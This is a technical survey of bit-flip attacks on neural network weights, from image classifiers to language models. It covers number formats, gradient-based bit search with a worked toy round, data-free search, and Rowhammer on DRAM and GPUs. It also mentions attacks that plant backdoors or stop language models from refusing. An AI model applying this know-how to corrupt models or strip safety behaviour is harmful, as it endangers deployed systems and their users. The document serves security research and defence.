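# Bit-flip attacks on neural networks: from computer-vision models to large language models

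## How weights are stored and what one flipped bit does

A bit-flip attack changes a few chosen bits in the stored weights of a trained neural network, so that the network fails or behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers first developed the attack on image classifiers and have since extended it to large language models. The attacker changes only the working copy of the weights in memory, not the original file on disk or the software that runs the network. The attack often flips fewer than thirty bits out of many millions or billions.

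Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training. ResNet-18, a small image classifier common in this literature, has nearly 12 million of them, and current language models have billions. Inference means running the trained network on an input. The computer combines the input with the first layer's weights, passes the result to the second layer, and continues until the last layer produces a label or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Inference reads the weights without changing them. The serving software copies them from disk into memory once, when it loads the model, and every query then runs on that copy.

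Most attacks on neural networks alter the input rather than the weights. An adversarial example is an image with small alterations that lead a classifier to the wrong label. The attacker has to alter each image separately, and unaltered images still get their correct labels. Data poisoning alters the training set, which requires access before training ends. A bit-flip attack needs access to neither the input nor the training set, as Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan point out in *TFL* (2026). In the threat model of *T-BFA* (2020), the attacker can flip chosen bits in memory but cannot change the input. Bit-flip attacks are less precise, however, because one altered model has to process every input. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, could therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing but no lower, whereas adversarial examples, made one image at a time, can reduce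 it to zero.

### Weights as integers

How much a weight changes when one of its bits flips depends on the number format. Quantised models, the simpler case, save memory and time by storing weights as small integers, usually of 8 bits (INT8). *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method. The largest absolute weight in a block is divided by 127 to give the scale, then every weight in the block is divided by the scale and rounded to the nearest integer. Inference multiplies the integer by the scale to approximately recover the original weight. If the largest absolute weight is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.117 becomes the integer 23, which stands for 0.115.

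Computers store signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit integer, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the places that hold a 1. So 23 is 00010111, or 16 + 4 + 2 + 1. Flipping the lowest bit gives 22, a negligible change. Flipping the top bit instead gives 10010111, which is −128 + 23 = −105. At a scale of 0.005, that flip changes the weight from 0.115 to −0.525.

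The error is large and the sign is wrong, but −0.525 is still an ordinary size for a weight in this layer. According to *SANAI* (2026), flipping bit *j* changes the integer by 2ʲ, so the worst flip changes it by half the range. All 256 eight-bit patterns represent integers from −128 to 127. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that two's complement has no pattern for infinity or an invalid number.

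### Weights as floating-point numbers

Language models with billions of weights commonly run in 16-bit floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set the scale of the number, and the mantissa bits hold its digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16 (bfloat16) has 8 and 7, which gives it the enormous range of the 32-bit format FP32 at the price of fewer digits. In both, an ordinary number has the value

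± 1.*m* × 2^(*E* − bias),

where *m* is the mantissa, *E* the stored exponent, and the bias a constant: 15 in FP16, 127 in BF16.

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) works through the FP16 weight −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, about −0.109. Its stored exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the third mantissa bit gives −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, about −0.117. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01011 to 11011, which is 27, and the weight becomes −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168. In BF16, the same flip adds 128 to the stored exponent instead of 16, and the weight becomes about −3.7 × 10³⁷. The table compares these flips with the integer ones, and every result is calculated from the definitions above.

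| Format | Value before | Bit flipped | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 23 | lowest | 22 |
| INT8 | 23 | top (sign) | −105 |
| FP16 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | third mantissa bit | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ |
| FP16 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | sign | 1.75 × 2⁻⁴ |
| FP16 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | top exponent bit | −1.75 × 2¹² |
| BF16 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | top exponent bit | −1.75 × 2¹²⁴ |
| FP16 or BF16 | 1.0 | top exponent bit | infinity |
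| FP16 or BF16 | 1.5 | top exponent bit | NaN (invalid number) |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) derives general rules for how much one flipped bit changes a value. A mantissa flip changes the value by at most half its magnitude, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its magnitude. Flipping exponent bit *p*, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by the same factor if it goes from 1 to 0.

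In a typical weight, most of the danger comes from a flip in the top exponent bit. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight larger. In a BF16 weight of magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, the next three exponent bits are all 1. Flipping any of them shrinks the weight to almost zero, which amounts to deleting one weight among billions.

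Values from 1 up to 2 are a special case. Their stored exponent equals the bias, which is a 0 followed by ones, so flipping the top bit makes it all ones. Both formats reserve that pattern for infinity if the mantissa is all zeros and for NaN ("not a number") otherwise. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives a finite result for this flip, about 3.1 × 10³⁸ for the value 1.5 in FP32. FP32 has the same 8 exponent bits as BF16, so the stored exponent goes from 127 to 255, and the result is NaN because the mantissa of 1.5 is not all zeros. Even without the reserved pattern, the result would be 1.5 × 2¹²⁸, about 5.1 × 10³⁸, which is more than FP32 can hold. The incorrect figure is only an illustration in the paper's background section. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) correctly lists the outcomes for BF16: a factor of 2¹²⁸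 up or down, infinity, or NaN.

An attacker may want to avoid creating a NaN, because any sum or product that includes one is also NaN. The invalid value then spreads through the layers and can stop the program with an error. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) consider this a weakness of careless exponent flips because it reveals the attack, so they search only for flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range.

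Measurements on hardware match the arithmetic. In *GPUHammer* (2025), bit flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) damaged image classifiers when they hit the top exponent bit of FP16 weights, but had a negligible effect when they hit mantissa bits. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), electromagnetic pulses turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in the affected stretch into NaN and pushed others past 10³⁰. In FP16, which has a shorter exponent, about 0.1% became NaN. The pulses did less damage when weights were stored in integer formats.

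### How far the integer cap reaches

Integer storage limits how much one flip can change a weight, but floating-point storage sets no useful limit. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a flip adds an error to an integer, bounded by the integer's range, but multiplies a floating-point number.

The cap does not apply to every number in a quantised model, though. Each quantised layer has a scale, which is usually a floating-point number. If the scale's top exponent bit flips, every weight in the layer grows by the same huge factor. Bacellar and colleagues treat this as rare, which is reasonable for natural errors because a layer with a million weights has 8 million weight bits and only a few dozen bits of scale, but an attacker can choose which bit to flip. Guo and colleagues point out in *SBFA* that BitsAndBytes, a widely used quantisation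 library, also leaves small tensors such as biases and normalisation weights in floating point, even in an "INT8" model. They consider an attack on both integers and floating-point numbers the more realistic test.

Capping how much one weight can change does not limit the harm to the model, which also depends on which bit is flipped.

### Random flips and targeted flips

Targeted bit flips, at positions a search has selected for their effect on the model, can do far more damage than random flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays or failing memory cells. Rakin and colleagues compared the two on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet images. One hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 targeted bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers found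 those bits with progressive bit search, which ranks bits by gradient and tests the best candidates.

When weights are stored as floating-point numbers, an attacker hardly needs to search for a bit to flip. In one experiment, flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly picked weight was enough to ruin the network, so the researchers turned to quantised models as a harder target. Language models can be just as brittle. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one random exponent flip in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, reduced its accuracy to 6%.

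Still, most random flips do little harm, and some of the alarming figures need careful interpretation. Ko and colleagues injected random errors into Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, at one bit position at a time. Sign and mantissa errors did no significant harm until they reached a rate of one in 100,000 bits. For the top exponent bit, a rate that produced about 1.5 flips per trial brought the model's performance close to guessing in 10 of 100 trials. But the test covered 156 billion intermediate results and only about 1 billion weights, so nearly all of those flips must have hit intermediate results, which inference soon discards. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which bit positions matter than of how often a damaged weight ruins the model.

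For integer weights, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives a better idea of how often random flips cause serious damage. It reports 500 trials on an INT8 version of OPT-125M, another small language model, with three random flips in every 10,000 bits. Judging from the model's size, that is roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 of them its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, went past 100. Further tests traced failures of this kind to single bits. The model's redundancy therefore absorbs nearly all flips, except those in a few bits that an attacker can search for.

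### What the attacker knows and can do

Most studies assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that the attacker also knows where each weight sits in memory and can flip any bit there precisely. Real attacks are much more limited, because only some memory cells will flip. Knowing the weights is easier, because many services run open models that anyone can download, as Coalson and colleagues argue. The attacker can then search a private copy for bits to flip and needs the victim's machine only for the flips. The attacker may not need the exact weights. Wang and colleagues chose bits on public language models and flipped the same positions, without a new search, in image-and-text models built on top of them. Some of those single flips cut the second model's accuracy by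 at least half.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can cause faults in the memory that holds the weights. The attacker usually runs a program on the same cloud machine as the victim's and uses Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows. Studies on GPUs often also assume that error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can detect and repair some errors, is off. This assumption limits where the results apply, but it is plausible because ECC takes up memory and slows it down, and Yamamoto and Matsuura report that some cloud providers leave it off by default.

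The attacker may want to make the model useless, force wrong answers to chosen inputs, plant a backdoor that responds to a secret trigger, stop an aligned language model from refusing harmful requests, or make it produce endless text at the customer's expense.

A flipped weight keeps affecting every query until someone reloads the model from a clean file. *FATCAT* (2026) contrasts this with a passing fault, in experiments on a model that produces action plans. A hardware pulse during inference spoiled one plan and left the next ones sound. A pulse while the weights were loading corrupted the stored copy. In one case, eight weights, all smaller than 0.05 in magnitude, changed to values such as −24,768, and all eight of the test plans that followed were erratic.

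## How the first attacks found the bits that matter in vision models

The first attacks on a network's stored numbers changed whole parameters rather than single bits. Liu, Wei and colleagues described two such attacks in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017). The single bias attack changes one bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. Each class has its own neuron in the output layer, so raising one bias there raises the score of one class for every input. This is easy to notice, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the attack as suited to cases where stealth does not matter. The second attack is harder to notice. It uses gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network, to find parameter changes that alter the class assigned to one chosen input and affect other inputs as little as possible. According to *Defensive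 Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Liu and colleagues searched layer by layer and then compressed the changes. They tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

*Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) reports that changing only the biases of the last layer could change the model's classification of at most one or two chosen images. Another limitation of the 2017 work is that it was a software simulation, so it left open whether a physical fault could produce the changes it assumed.

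In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) caused faults physically, by firing a laser at a cheap microcontroller with its package opened while it ran a tiny three-layer network. The laser made the processor skip an instruction. They timed the pulse to hit during the activation function, the nonlinear function that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In a neuron with ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, the skipped instruction forced the output to zero. A sigmoid neuron returned 1 − *y* instead of *y*, and a tanh neuron returned −*y*. Faults in softmax, the function that turns the final scores into probabilities, produced no output or invalid numbers.

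Breier and colleagues then simulated the same faults in a larger MNIST classifier. To succeed more than half the time, the attacker had to disturb at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer if those neurons used sigmoid or tanh, and three quarters if they used ReLU. A skipped instruction leaves the weights intact, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack for every image. They also calculated that flipping one exponent bit would turn an output of 2.43 into 622.08 and so push softmax towards a chosen class, but they did not test this.

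### Why floating-point models were easy targets

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits, including exponent bits, one at a time in the stored parameters of 19 image classifiers. They measured the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy before the flip. A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a drop of more than 10%. For eight MNIST models, they tried every bit of every parameter. The same test on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

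In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every model also had parameters for which one flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. Hong and colleagues counted the harmful flips by direction in five of the models, and all of them went from 0 to 1, including 1,185,964 in AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. Flips from 1 to 0 did no comparable damage because clearing an exponent bit only shrinks the weight.

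ReLU explains why the vulnerable share is about half. When a negative weight becomes hugely negative, the neuron's sum usually does too, and ReLU replaces it with zero. When a positive weight becomes huge, ReLU lets the resulting large sum through, and it overwhelms every other signal. Hong and colleagues checked this by retraining one MNIST model with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Capping the activations lowered the share. In AlexNet on ImageNet, a version of ReLU whose output never exceeds 6 cut it from 47% to 3%, but also made the undamaged model much less accurate.

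An attacker therefore needs to know little about the model. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not control where flips landed, using records of real Rowhammer faults from 12 memory setups. They ran 25 trials on each setup, with up to 300 attempts per trial, against a program running VGG-16. On average, 15.6 of the 25 trials caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%, but results varied widely between setups, with 24 trials succeeding on the most fault-prone one and only one on another. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 trials, because model parameters filled most of its memory and flips elsewhere rarely mattered.

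Rakin and colleagues ruined a network by flipping one random exponent bit, but the counts by Hong and colleagues suggest that such a flip has closer to even odds of success, even when success means milder damage. Either way, a clever search does little better than random flips.

Hong and colleagues flipped each bit, one at a time, in an 8-bit integer version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They found no vulnerable parameters among 62,600, compared with 49% in the floating-point version. They considered low-precision numbers a promising protection, limited mainly by the effort of retraining large models. But they had tested only single flips on one small network. Rakin and colleagues asked what several well-chosen flips could do together. The question had practical importance because hardware such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit already ran networks on 8-bit integers.

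### Progressive bit search

There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits, which is too many to try. Rakin and colleagues' method, progressive bit search, builds the set one flip at a time.

The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of images, *x*. The loss, *L*, is a number that is low when the network's outputs match their targets and high when they do not. As targets, *t*, the attacker uses the answers that the undamaged network gives to those images, so the correct labels are unnecessary. If *B* is the full set of stored weight bits and *B̂* the set after the attack, the aim is to

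maximise *L*(*f*(*x*; *B̂*), *t*) − *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*), *t*),

where *f* is the network and *B̂* may differ from *B* in at most *N* bits. Training lowers the loss by adjusting weights. This attack raises it by adjusting bits, with a cap on how many.

**The gradient for each bit.** Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training, computes how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. This slope is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*. An 8-bit weight equals its layer's scale, Δ, times the sum of its bits' place values, so the slope for a bit is the slope for the weight multiplied by what the bit is worth:

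∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*w* × Δ × 2ⁱ for the seven lower bits, and
∂*L*/∂*b*₇ = −∂*L*/∂*w* × Δ × 128 for the top bit.

Within one weight, the top bit always has the steepest slope, twice that of the next.

**The flip rule.** A bit's harmful value is 1 if the slope is positive, because the loss is then higher when the bit is 1, and 0 if the slope is negative. The attacker flips a bit only if it doesn't already hold its harmful value. Rakin and colleagues write this as a mask, *m* = *b* ⊕ (sign(∂*L*/∂*b*)/2 + 0.5), where ⊕ is "exclusive or" and the bit flips if *m* is 1. Their formula ranks bits only by the size of the slope, so a working search also has to skip bits that already hold their harmful value.

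In each layer, the attacker picks the bit whose slope has the largest absolute value. Because a slope only describes the effect of a tiny change, and a bit cannot change by a tiny amount, the attacker then flips the chosen bit, runs the images through the network, records the actual loss and restores the bit.

The attacker tries one candidate flip per layer, records the loss for each, and keeps the flip that produced the highest loss. For a network with 20 layers, each round takes one gradient computation and 20 trial runs.

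The attacker then computes all the gradients again, because every flip changes those of the remaining bits, and repeats the process until the accuracy collapses or the attack reaches the limit. A later round may reverse an earlier flip, but this happened in only one of the 60 CIFAR-10 trials that Rakin and colleagues report.

The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never reconsiders the set of flips as a whole. A smaller set may do as much damage, so the published counts are upper limits on the number of flips an attacker needs.

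### One round on a toy network

A classifier with four weights is enough to show a complete round. It takes two inputs, has one hidden neuron with ReLU, and outputs one score for "cat" and one for "dog". Its weights are 4-bit integers to keep the numbers short. Their bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, and the scale is 0.25 in both layers.

The first-layer weights are the integers 5 and −7, which stand for 1.25 and −1.75. For the input (3, 1), the hidden neuron computes 3 × 1.25 − 1 × 1.75 = 2. The second-layer weights are 7 for cat and 3 for dog, which stand for 1.75 and 0.75, so the scores are 3.5 and 1.5. Softmax converts the difference of 2 into a probability of 88% for cat. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.127.

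Backpropagation gives these slopes for the top bits:

| Weight | Integer | Bits | Slope for top bit | Flip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first input | 5 | 0101 | +0.715 | flip 0 to 1 |
| Layer 1, second input | −7 | 1001 | +0.238 | leave, already 1 |
| Layer 2, cat | 7 | 0111 | +0.477 | flip 0 to 1 |
| Layer 2, dog | 3 | 0011 | −0.477 | leave, already 0 |

In layer 1 the candidate is the top bit of the 5, and in layer 2 it is the top bit of the 7, because each has a larger slope than any lower bit in its layer that the rule allows the attacker to flip.

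Flipping the first candidate bit turns the stored 5 into −3, which makes the weight −0.75. The hidden neuron's sum becomes −4, ReLU replaces it with 0, and both scores are 0. Each class now has a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.693. The attacker restores the bit and tries the other candidate, which turns 7 into −1, a weight of −0.25. The cat score drops to −0.5 while the dog score stays at 1.5, so the probability of cat is 12% and the loss is 2.127. The attacker keeps this second flip because it produces the higher loss.

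The layer-1 bit had the steeper slope, but flipping it did less damage because ReLU cut the change short, an effect the gradient did not capture. The trial runs catch such errors. Recomputing the gradients also matters, because once the network favours dog, a larger hidden value raises the loss instead of lowering it, so the slopes in layer 1 change sign. The best candidate there is now the top bit of the −7, which the rule previously excluded. Flipping it would raise the loss to 4.02.

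### Results on ImageNet and their spread

Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18 to guessing with a median of 13 bit flips across five trials, each using a different batch of images. They counted flips until accuracy fell below 0.2%. Flipping 100 random bits had almost no effect. The 8-bit model they attacked started at 69.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the floating-point original. AlexNet took 17 flips, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 each.

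The search needs few images. Batches of 16 to 256 all worked on ResNet-18, and larger batches did not reliably help, since a batch of 32 did better than one of 256. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 gave no consistent protection in the CIFAR-10 tests, and neither did training the network to withstand the bit flips that damaged it most.

The choice of batch matters more than the medians from five trials suggest. In *ZeBRA*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2019 search 50 times on each of four 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a new batch of 64 images each time. The average number of flips was between 22 and 31, and across their CIFAR-10 tests about 26% of runs failed to reduce accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, within 50 flips. Rakin and colleagues had mostly needed fewer than 20 flips on the same architectures. Some of the gap may arise because they stopped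 once accuracy fell below 11%. Park and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, 50 runs are better evidence than five, and an attacker with one arbitrary batch should expect to fail some of the time. This matters less for an attacker who can run the search repeatedly on a private copy of the model, because only the flips from the best run have to be made in the victim's memory.

### Do errors grow through the layers?

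Rakin and colleagues attribute the damage to the near-linearity of neural networks, which other researchers had proposed as an explanation for adversarial examples. Each layer mostly multiplies and adds, so an error in an early layer is multiplied again at every later layer and can be large by the time it reaches the output.

One experiment restricted the search to a single layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips in the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, about the level of random guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. When the search could use the whole network, it needed 15 flips, 9 of them in the first six layers.

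Growth through the layers may not be the only cause of this large contrast. The first convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 has 1,728 weights, and the network applies each of them at every position in the image. Twenty flips there damage more than 1% of the layer, and every later layer depends on its output. A weight in the last layer affects the score of only one class, so a flip there would do limited harm even if errors did not grow. Adding an error of the same size at different depths would separate these explanations better than flipping the same number of bits.

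Rakin and colleagues conclude that the linear account may be too simple and may not hold for every architecture. In ResNets, the search spread its flips fairly evenly over the layers instead of concentrating them at the start. These networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a signal can travel around a layer as well as through it. The paper shows that a few flips suffice in residual networks, but it doesn't really explain why.

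### Searching without real images

Progressive bit search needs images like those the victim's model handles. An attacker may not have any, for instance if they are medical scans. When Park and colleagues ran the search on random noise instead, the attack failed.

The model itself holds a partial record of its training data, however. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its values to a standard mean and spread. For use at inference, the layer stores the mean and standard deviation that it saw during training. Park and colleagues start from random images with randomly assigned labels and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

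0.2 × (classification loss) + 0.1 × Σ (‖*μ̃* − *μ*‖² + ‖*σ̃* − *σ*‖²),

where *μ* and *σ* are the stored statistics of each layer, *μ̃* and *σ̃* are those that the synthetic images produce, and the sum runs over the layers. The classification term makes the network recognise each image as its assigned label. The rest makes the images excite every layer roughly as real ones would, which matters because the slope for a weight depends on the values that flow into it. The attacker then runs the 2019 search unchanged on the finished images, and if the attack fails, makes a new batch and tries again.

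Park and colleagues report that attacks found with imitation images needed half as many flips on average as attacks found with real images on CIFAR-10, and about 1.6 times fewer on ImageNet. Retries probably account for at least part of this advantage, because their method can discard a bad batch and start over, whereas the 2019 search got one batch per run. In this comparison, they also used real validation images to decide when an attack had succeeded, which an attacker without data could not do. They evaluated a synthetic replacement for those images separately.

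Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, built synthetic images in nearly the same way but without the retries, and their results are more sober. Four flips cut a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, though, synthetic images had done better than real ones in only one of four comparisons, and there only slightly:

| Model and data | Accuracy before | After 30 flips, synthetic images | After 30 flips, real images |
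|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 3.6% | 3.94% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.34% | 11.05% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 15.08% | 10.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

These are averages of five runs, and some results vary widely between runs. The two papers provide good evidence that keeping the data secret does not protect a model, but only weak evidence that synthetic images are better. The method also depends on stored batch statistics, which most language models do not have.

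*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* uses neither the images nor the gradient search. It reports that flipping a single sign bit, found by a one-pass version of its method, cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 99.4%. This is surprising because Hong and colleagues had concluded in *Terminal Brain Damage* that sign flips change a weight too little to do severe damage. But on ImageNet models they had flipped only the top exponent bit, so their conclusion about signs came from smaller networks. The later result suggests that a weight's place in the network can matter as much as the size of the change.

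### Searching full-precision models

Attacks on floating-point models did not need a search in 2019, but a search can raise the odds of success from even to nearly certain. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, derived a rule for choosing bits in 32-bit weights. They differentiated the floating-point formula and found that the slope of the loss *L* with respect to the top exponent bit of a weight *w* is proportional to *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*. One gradient computation therefore ranks all the top exponent bits in the model. The slope is a very poor estimate of how much the loss will rise, because the flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The ranking still makes sense, because the actual change in the weight is also proportional to *w*.

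They tested the rule on two MNIST classifiers, a VGG-16 adapted to digits and a small network with about 50,000 weights. One flip caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.82 in the first and 0.87 in the second. A drop of about 0.9 corresponds to random guessing. The second network was small enough for them to also try every top exponent bit in turn, and the most harmful flip caused a drop of 0.88, barely more than the one the rule chose. Comparing candidates layer by layer, as progressive bit search does, did not improve the results.

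Levy and colleagues' random baseline is puzzling because one random flip of a top bit caused no measurable loss in 15 runs on either network, while Hong and colleagues had found about half of such flips harmful in similar MNIST models. Levy and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so their method's advantage over random flipping is less certain than its agreement with the exhaustive search.

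Levy and colleagues also tried a stealthier attack, in which every altered weight had to stay between the smallest and largest values of the original model so that a simple range check would not detect it. Under this restriction, a floating-point model behaves much like a quantised one. A single flip had no effect on VGG-16, but 35 flips reduced its accuracy by 29% in relative terms, and 70 flips by 84%. Recomputing the gradients between rounds of flips also became useful again. VGG-16 lost only 8% of its accuracy when they chose all 70 flips from a single set of gradients, compared with 84% when they chose them in ten rounds of seven and recomputed the gradients each time.

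## Flipping bits in real memory, from processors to GPUs

Most published attacks are simulations in which the attacker can flip any bit the search selects, in either direction. In real memory, only a small share of the cells will flip, and each of these cells flips in only one direction. Physical attacks, which usually use Rowhammer, have to work within these limits.

### Why repeated access flips bits

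DRAM, the working memory of computers and graphics cards, stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. A charged cell stands for one value and an empty cell for the other. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row of cells by reading its bits and writing them back. Current graphics memory refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

To read data, the memory has to open the whole row that holds it by switching the voltage on a wire that runs along the row. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) explains that this switching makes the cells in adjacent rows lose their charge faster. A single access has no lasting effect, but thousands of accesses between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell so far that it reads as empty, and the next refresh then writes the wrong value back. The attacker's program never writes to the damaged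 row, so the operating system's limits on where each program may write don't prevent the flip.

The number of memory accesses needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together. *GPUHammer* cites measurements of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older kind of computer memory; 10,000 for its successor, DDR4; and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power kind common in phones.

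Cells also vary slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. Even under heavy disturbance, most keep enough charge to last until the next refresh, and only the weakest fail. The disturbance drains charge and hardly ever adds any, so a weak cell that flips almost always goes from charged to empty. Whether "charged" stands for 1 or 0 depends on the cell's place in the chip's wiring, so some weak cells turn a 1 into a 0 and others turn a 0 into a 1. The direction matters a great deal for floating-point weights, because all the harmful flips that Hong and colleagues counted by direction went from 0 to 1.

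Memory chips since DDR4 have included a defence called target row refresh, which tracks heavily accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at once, and researchers have bypassed it on DDR4, DDR5 and graphics memory.

### An attack limited to the cells that flip

Yao and colleagues were the first to attack quantised models on real hardware. Hong and colleagues had earlier simulated Rowhammer on floating-point models. In early tests, Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in a quantised model caused no visible loss of accuracy 99% of the time, so their attack had to combine several chosen flips that the machine's memory could produce.

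Their search ranks bits by gradient, as in progressive bit search, but also accounts for which of the machine's cells flip and in which direction. It skips any bit that no available cell could flip in the needed direction. It also has to avoid some combinations of bits, because two useful bits may lie so close together in the weight file that they share one block of memory, and the machine may have no block with weak cells in both places.

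In tests on four datasets for image classification and speech recognition, the attack reduced 12 network architectures to random guessing. Each model needed between 2 and 24 flips, which took minutes. Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips for ResNet-18 in simulation, which is in the middle of this range, so being restricted to weak cells seems to hinder the attacker little. Yao and colleagues give a good reason for this. Many different sets of bits would ruin a model, so if the memory cannot produce one set of flips, the attacker can search for another.

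However, the attacker had to flip only the chosen bits. Extra flips reduced the damage, which surprised Yao and colleagues and suggests that the chosen flips work in combination. Besides the usual requirements of knowing the weights and running a program on the victim's machine, the attacker needed permission to read the victim's weight file. A cloud customer in a separate virtual machine would not normally have that permission.

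In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) claim that a malicious supplier can reduce the need for such precision by rearranging a model's weights before release, so that damaging bits lie close together and a single localised fault can reach them. The rearrangement preserves the weight values and, apart from rounding differences, the model's normal output. In software, one flip within a chosen region of 4,096 bytes raised the perplexity of StableLM2-1.6B, a small language model, from 11.53 to 68.29. With the original arrangement, a flip in the same region left it near 11.5. But a search had selected the exact bit to flip, so this test did not reduce the required precision much. Wang and colleagues then fired electromagnetic pulses at an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots. The pulses corrupted several bits at once, and none of 2,500 attempts hit the intended part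 of the model.

### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands on graphics cards

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR6, while the most powerful data-centre GPUs use HBM, which stacks the memory chips. For a decade, nobody had shown Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. A GPU takes about four times as long as a processor to fetch data from memory and refreshes that memory more often, which leaves less time to disturb a row. Nvidia also does not disclose how addresses map to physical rows.

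*GPUHammer* overcame these obstacles on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. It produced eight flips across four banks, which are sections of a memory chip. A single flip in a top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56 and 80 percentage points. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) give an example on the project's website in which accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. Coalson and colleagues used the same kind of fault in a test on a language model's refusals.

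The attack had two important conditions: ECC was off, and the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, with data from both in the same memory bank. Some cloud services allow such sharing, but a company that runs its model on GPUs it shares with nobody would not be exposed to this attacker.

Having only eight flips also limits the attacker. They correspond to about 16 flips per gigabyte, or one vulnerable cell in roughly 500 million, so the weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 would cover about 0.2 vulnerable cells on average. GPUHammer could therefore ruin a floating-point model with one flip in a lucky position, but it would have struggled to make 13 chosen flips in a quantised model.

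In April 2026, three teams announced stronger attacks, called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. These attacks targeted the GPU's page tables instead of model weights. A page table records which piece of physical memory each program address refers to. If a bit flip changes an entry, an address in the attacker's program can point to someone else's memory. All three attacks then took control of the host computer, which contains the GPU.

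This matters for models even though none of the three attacks was designed to target them. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can overwrite any weight with any value, without having to find a small set of damaging bits. The flip counts in most of the literature matter only for an attacker who lacks this access.

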